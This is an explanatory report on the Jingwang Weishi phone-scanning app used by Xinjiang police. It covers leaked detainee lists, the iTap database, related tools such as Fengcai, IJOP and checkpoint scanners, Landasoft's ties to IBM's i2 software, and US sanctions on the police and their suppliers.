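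Human Rights in China found nine lists of detainees that Xinjiang's internet office had published between February and December 2017, the year the app appeared. They covered 110 people in 96 cases. Some had stored "violent, terrorist" audio or video, and others had spread it or posted rumours. The authorities detained one person for keeping videos with titles such as "wearing veils" and "jihad". They had found most of the material on the messaging services WeChat and QQ. About 12% was in a category for mobile phones and apps, which might include files found by Jingwang Weishi, but the organisation's account does not mention the app.

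A Uyghur interviewee told Human Rights Watch in 2018 about a 60-year-old cellmate who had sent his daughter a recording of an Islamic teaching, which she passed to a friend. The father received six years in prison and the daughter three. This is a single secondhand account, and it doesn't include how police learned of the recording.

The largest set of cases is in a leaked spreadsheet from Aksu, a prefecture in western Xinjiang. It names over 2,000 people detained in "political education" camps between mid-2016 and late 2018. Human Rights Watch analysed the list in *China* (2020) and considers it authentic, partly because Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 close relatives on it. Just over 200 of the people listed, about 10%, were held for "terrorism" or "extremism", although officials did not accuse any of them of committing or plotting violence.

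Only about 40 of the 200 people were in this group because they had themselves downloaded or shared banned content. The rest were relatives of someone who had done so or of someone detained for terrorism or extremism. Human Rights Watch's 2023 summary leaves out this breakdown and links the whole 10% to multimedia files. The spreadsheet does not describe the files, so nobody can check whether they were on the master list.

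Nothing links the Aksu detainees to Jingwang Weishi. IJOP, the region's system for combining data, had apparently flagged them. Some of the detentions took place before the app existed, and there is no evidence that Aksu required it. No published account identifies anyone whom police detained because of a match found by Jingwang Weishi.

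## Where did the results go, and how did the app fit into police data collection?

Jingwang Weishi sent its results to a Landasoft server, and they ended up in iTap, the data system the company had built for Urumqi's police. The uploads did not include the owner's name, but police could probably find it from the phone number. Xinjiang's measures for implementing the Counter-Terrorism Law require phone companies to register customers under their real names, as Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* explained in 2019.

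### The iTap database

Most of what outsiders know about iTap comes from the leaked database, which is 52 gigabytes and has close to 250 million rows in over 1,600 tables. The Intercept concluded that Urumqi's Public Security Bureau and the Xinjiang Public Security Bureau, which covers the whole region, appeared to maintain and use it. Besides Jingwang Weishi and Baixing Anquan, the dozen or so linked apps included one that gathered evidence from apps such as WeChat and Outlook, and another that drew diagrams of people's relationships.

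The figures below come from The Intercept, except for the last row, which is from the Xinjiang Documentation Project at the University of British Columbia. The project studied reports that officials and residents sent to the Urumqi police.

| Type of record | Number | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Text messages | close to 11 million | 1 year 11 months |
| Phone calls (who took part and for how long) | 11.8 million | 1 year 10 months |
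| Phone contacts | 7 million | 1 year 11 months |
| Details of handsets and SIM cards | about 255,000 | 1 year 11 months |
| Checkpoint stops | over 2 million | 2 years |
| Reports from officials and residents | over 400,000 | April 2017 to April 2019 |

Jingwang Weishi uploaded only matches and basic details of the phone, so the texts, calls and contacts came from elsewhere. Most of the handset records probably did too. They contain the same identifiers as the app's uploads, but there are only 255,000 of them, while the app scanned 1.2 million phones. The devices that police plugged into phones at checkpoints are a more likely source.

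The 400,000 reports came in through what the Xinjiang Documentation Project calls a "Report App", built by Landasoft. This was probably Baixing Anquan, which had the same purpose and came out in April 2017, the month the reports begin.

iTap was useful to police because it combined these records. According to Human Rights Watch, the software brought together people's contacts, locations, vehicles, bank accounts and internet accounts, and could uncover relationships that they had not disclosed. Landasoft's chief executive said the company wanted to be the "Chinese version of Palantir", a US firm that sells data analysis to police and intelligence agencies. An officer who saw a match from Jingwang Weishi might therefore also have been able to see whom the phone's owner called and where police had stopped them.

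### Other tools for checking phones

Police in Xinjiang had several ways to find out what was on a phone. Jingwang Weishi collected less data than the others that searched phones directly, but it was the only one that relied on owners to run the search.

| Tool | Who used it | Time on the phone | What it collected | Where the data went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jingwang Weishi | Residents, on their own Android phones | Until the owner removed it | Device identifiers and matches | Landasoft's server, then iTap |
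| Fengcai | Border police, on travellers' phones | The length of the search | Texts, contacts, calendar, dialled numbers, list of apps, matches | A police computer nearby |
| "Anti-terrorism sword" | Police at checkpoints | A few minutes, by cable | Texts, contacts, banned files | IJOP |
| IJOP app | Officials, on their own phones | Not on the resident's phone | Whatever the official entered | IJOP |

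Cure53 spent ten days in late March 2019 examining Fengcai by reading its decompiled code and running it. The app copied every text message, contact and calendar entry on the phone. It also searched storage for phone numbers and email addresses left by certain Chinese apps. To find banned files, it hashed everything in external storage, so it would have detected a banned file even if someone had changed the extension, which could hide a file from Jingwang Weishi.

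Cure53 worked out from the code how a search probably went. An officer took the traveller's unlocked phone, installed Fengcai and connected the phone to a police Wi-Fi hotspot. The officer then scanned the phone, uploaded the data to a computer on the same network and uninstalled the app. The upload had no encryption or password. The app left behind only a small encrypted file that recorded when the scan took place, perhaps for comparison with later scans.

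Cure53 judged Fengcai "more intrusive" than Jingwang Weishi, which is clearly right for a single search, because Fengcai requested more permissions and took private messages that Jingwang Weishi could not read. Cure53 also suggested that the apps might differ in consent, because an officer installed Fengcai by force. That argument is weaker, since residents of Urumqi were ordered to install Jingwang Weishi. Jingwang Weishi also stayed on people's phones and scanned them repeatedly, while travellers encountered Fengcai only when they crossed the border.

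Cure53's report calls the border app, Fengcai, "BXAQ". Landasoft's tip-sending app, Baixing Anquan, has the same abbreviation but is a different program. Fengcai's code points to FiberHome, a Chinese telecommunications company, rather than Landasoft, and also contains FiberHome's Chinese name, Fenghuo. Cure53's findings about "BXAQ" copying text messages are therefore not evidence that Baixing Anquan did so.

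In Urumqi, police at checkpoints made people plug their phones into devices called "anti-terrorism swords", which came from several manufacturers. The devices copied contacts and text messages, could display WeChat messages, and checked pictures, recordings, videos and documents against a list of banned items. A former resident whom Human Rights Watch calls Nurmuhemmet described officers plugging in an iPhone at a traffic stop and handing it back five minutes later. Jingwang Weishi ran only on Android, so these devices covered phones that the app could not.

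Police reports from Qidaowan, an area of Urumqi with about 30,000 residents, show how routine these checks were. Officers used the devices on 1,860 people in one week of March 2018 and 2,057 in one week of April. The April report gives the result as "No suspects". The April figure equals about 7% of the population, though some of those people may only have been passing through. The area had 40 small police stations, which averaged about seven checks each per day that week.

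According to the Xinjiang Documentation Project, officials reported that Muslims were avoiding the checks by using simple phones or leaving their phones at home, which would also have protected them from Jingwang Weishi. Han residents complained about the checks, mostly saying that the system should not inconvenience non-Muslims.

Officers also looked at installed apps, which Jingwang Weishi did not examine. In October 2017, Urumqi police recorded "foreign obscure software" on the phone of Feng Siyu, a Han Chinese academic who had studied abroad. They noted that the software had come with the phone and that she did not use it. She is thought to have been sentenced to two years in prison in February 2018. The software may not have been the reason. An anthropologist told The Intercept that her travel and her work with a prominent Uyghur scholar had probably drawn attention to her.

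The IJOP app gave officials tasks and sent their answers to IJOP, but it did not scan phones itself. Human Rights Watch's *China’s ‘Big Brother’ App*, an interview with the researcher who led the group's research on the app, explains that it sometimes told an official to search a person's phone and log the result. The official could record "violent terrorism audio-visuals", suspicious websites or unusual software. Cure53's *Analysis-Report Chinese Police App “IJOP”* (2018) describes a form for recording which encrypted messaging apps and virtual private networks (VPNs, which can get around internet censorship) a person used.

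### Did matches reach IJOP?

IJOP collected data from checkpoints, cameras, petrol stations and officials' visits to homes, and sent orders to police to investigate people. Police documents in the leaked database show that data from the plug-in devices went into IJOP. No published document shows that matches from Jingwang Weishi did.

The question matters because an order from IJOP could seriously affect even people with nothing to hide. In a case police reported in 2018, they received an IJOP order to look into a WeChat group that had offered free travel to a relative of an alleged extremist. They picked up a Uyghur man who had never heard of the group, and wrote that they had no suspicions about him. They still confiscated his phone, sent it to an internet police unit and had his household watched, apparently because of his sister's religious activities.

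Some evidence connects Jingwang Weishi to IJOP. According to an Open Technology Fund memo quoted by Cure53, the same server hosted Jingwang Weishi, Fengcai and the IJOP app. This suggests that one organisation distributed all three, but apps downloaded from one server can send their data to different places.

The IJOP app's code refers to a police operation called "913", which, according to Human Rights Watch, seems to have targeted people with "problematic" content or software on their phones. IJOP's alert gave officials the IMEI of the target's phone, so IJOP must have received information about phones from somewhere. Jingwang Weishi could have been one source, since it uploaded the IMEI of every phone with a match. But the alert also included data on nearby phone masts and on whether the person had removed "unlawful software". Jingwang Weishi collected neither, so at least some of the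 data probably came from another tool.

The device identifiers could have been useful even without a match. Some checkpoints had "data doors" that secretly read the MAC address and IMEI of phones as people walked through, and IJOP could use these identifiers to identify people. Jingwang Weishi had collected the same identifiers, along with phone numbers, for 1.2 million phones. Police could have used these records to find out who was carrying a phone that a data door had detected. There is no evidence that they did, and they may have had other ways to get this information.

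Officials may also have entered matches into IJOP by hand. Typing a match seen in iTap into the IJOP app would leave no trace in either app's code. Human Rights Watch, which has examined both systems, wrote in 2023 that "the precise relationships among them remain unclear."

Human Rights Watch was more definite about iTap, which it said received data from both Jingwang Weishi and Fengcai. The table of scan results is strong evidence that iTap received data from Jingwang Weishi. The evidence it describes for Fengcai is the shared list of banned files, which does not show that the texts and contacts copied at the border ended up in iTap.

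### Landasoft's software and IBM

An Associated Press investigation has since tied Landasoft more closely to IJOP. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025) drew on leaked emails, a leaked copy of Landasoft's software, and interviews with former officials and engineers.

Police use a program called i2 to find connections in large amounts of data. IBM bought i2 in 2011 and licensed Landasoft to sell it to Chinese police. By April 2015 Landasoft was promoting a similar product of its own at an exhibition in Xinjiang. The leaked records show that the company had copied i2, and one of its project managers wrote in an email that the platform "is developed based on i2". Landasoft signed contracts with Xinjiang's police in autumn 2015.

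According to Kang, Landasoft's software powered IJOP. It combined police data into files on much of Xinjiang's population and gave people labels such as "went on pilgrimage" or "studied abroad". Officials then questioned people, calculated their risk scores and decided whom to detain. In one week of 2017, IJOP flagged 24,412 people as suspicious, and most of them were detained. Landasoft's emails show engineers rushing to fix a bug so that police could release hundreds of people whom the software had wrongly labelled high-risk.

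In May 2017, Kalbinur Sidik, a teacher whom officials put in charge of monitoring her building, saw a Landasoft program in a district office in Urumqi. It showed names with labels such as "Goes out at night" and "Overseas phone". When an official clicked the "Push Alert" button, the screen filled with the names of people police would detain and question.

IBM said it had cut ties with Landasoft in 2014 and did not know of any dealings between Landasoft and Xinjiang's police. It also said it had no record of anyone selling i2 to the police, although the leaked emails and marketing posts indicate that Landasoft did. Both could be true if Landasoft handled the sales without telling IBM. Landasoft did not respond.

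Human Rights Watch's earlier research linked IJOP to two subsidiaries of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned military contractor. Procurement notices name one as the system's supplier, and the other made the IJOP app. The claim that Landasoft's software powered IJOP could still be true, because a system this large could easily have had a main contractor and used another company's software for analysis. If so, Landasoft supplied both the app that scanned phones and part of the system that chose whom to investigate. The two would then have been easier to connect, but Kang does not mention Jingwang Weishi or report that anyone connected them.

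The Xinjiang government told the Associated Press that it uses surveillance technology to "prevent and combat terrorist and criminal activity", respects privacy and does not target any ethnic group, and it called the United States "a true surveillance state". The order to install Jingwang Weishi did apply to all ethnic groups, and Human Rights Watch found that most of the behaviour the IJOP app treated as suspicious had nothing to do with ethnicity or religion. But the claim that no ethnic group is targeted is hard to reconcile with the Urumqi database, which has a marker for finding Uyghurs that groups them with terrorists and former convicts, and no marker for Han Chinese.

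### US sanctions on the police and their suppliers

The United States has imposed two kinds of restriction on the Xinjiang Public Security Bureau. The first came on 9 October 2019, when the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, which means companies need a licence to supply it with US goods, software or technology. The official notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), also names 18 local police bureaus, including Urumqi's, a police college and eight companies. The US government refuses licences for most items by default and considers a few categories case by case.

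The second restriction is financial. On 9 July 2020, the Treasury froze any property the bureau had in the United States and generally barred Americans from doing business with it (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *Treasury Sanctions Chinese Entity and Officials*, 2020). The sanctions also covered four current or former officials, including Chen Quanguo, then Xinjiang's Communist Party secretary.

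Neither announcement mentions phone scanning. The 2019 notice refers to "high-technology surveillance". The U.S. Department of the Treasury said police used IJOP to track whom Uyghurs interacted with and what they read.

The Commerce Department added FiberHome and a subsidiary, Nanjing FiberHome Starrysky, to the Entity List on 5 June 2020. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2020) accuses both companies of enabling repression in Xinjiang but does not mention Fengcai. Landasoft is not in this notice or the one from 2019. The department regularly changes the list, so the two notices do not show whether it later added Landasoft or whether FiberHome is still on it.

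Putting Landasoft on the list could have had some effect, because the company used American products. During the crackdown it bought software from Pivotal, a US cloud company, and in 2018 it registered accounts with Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. Amazon said Landasoft's use of its cloud services was brief, very limited and not for the software used in the crackdown.

### Phone checks since 2018

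The leaked scan results stop in 2018, so they cannot show whether police still use Jingwang Weishi. When Human Rights Watch wrote in May 2023 that police "rely on" the master list, it was describing data from 2018 and 2019.

Phone checks have continued and spread. Human Rights Watch noted in 2023 that media were increasingly reporting them from across China. Police had used them in Tibetan areas, and to look for people who took part in the "white paper" protests of late 2022, in which demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper to oppose Covid restrictions or Communist Party rule. In these cases officers appeared to search the phones by hand. This is slower than a scan, but an officer can read messages and recognise a protest photo that isn't on any list.

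The authorities have also increasingly required people throughout China to install official apps, for purposes such as fighting online fraud, controlling Covid and spreading the party's ideology. Many of these apps collect locations, health data or national ID numbers, none of which Jingwang Weishi sent to the police.
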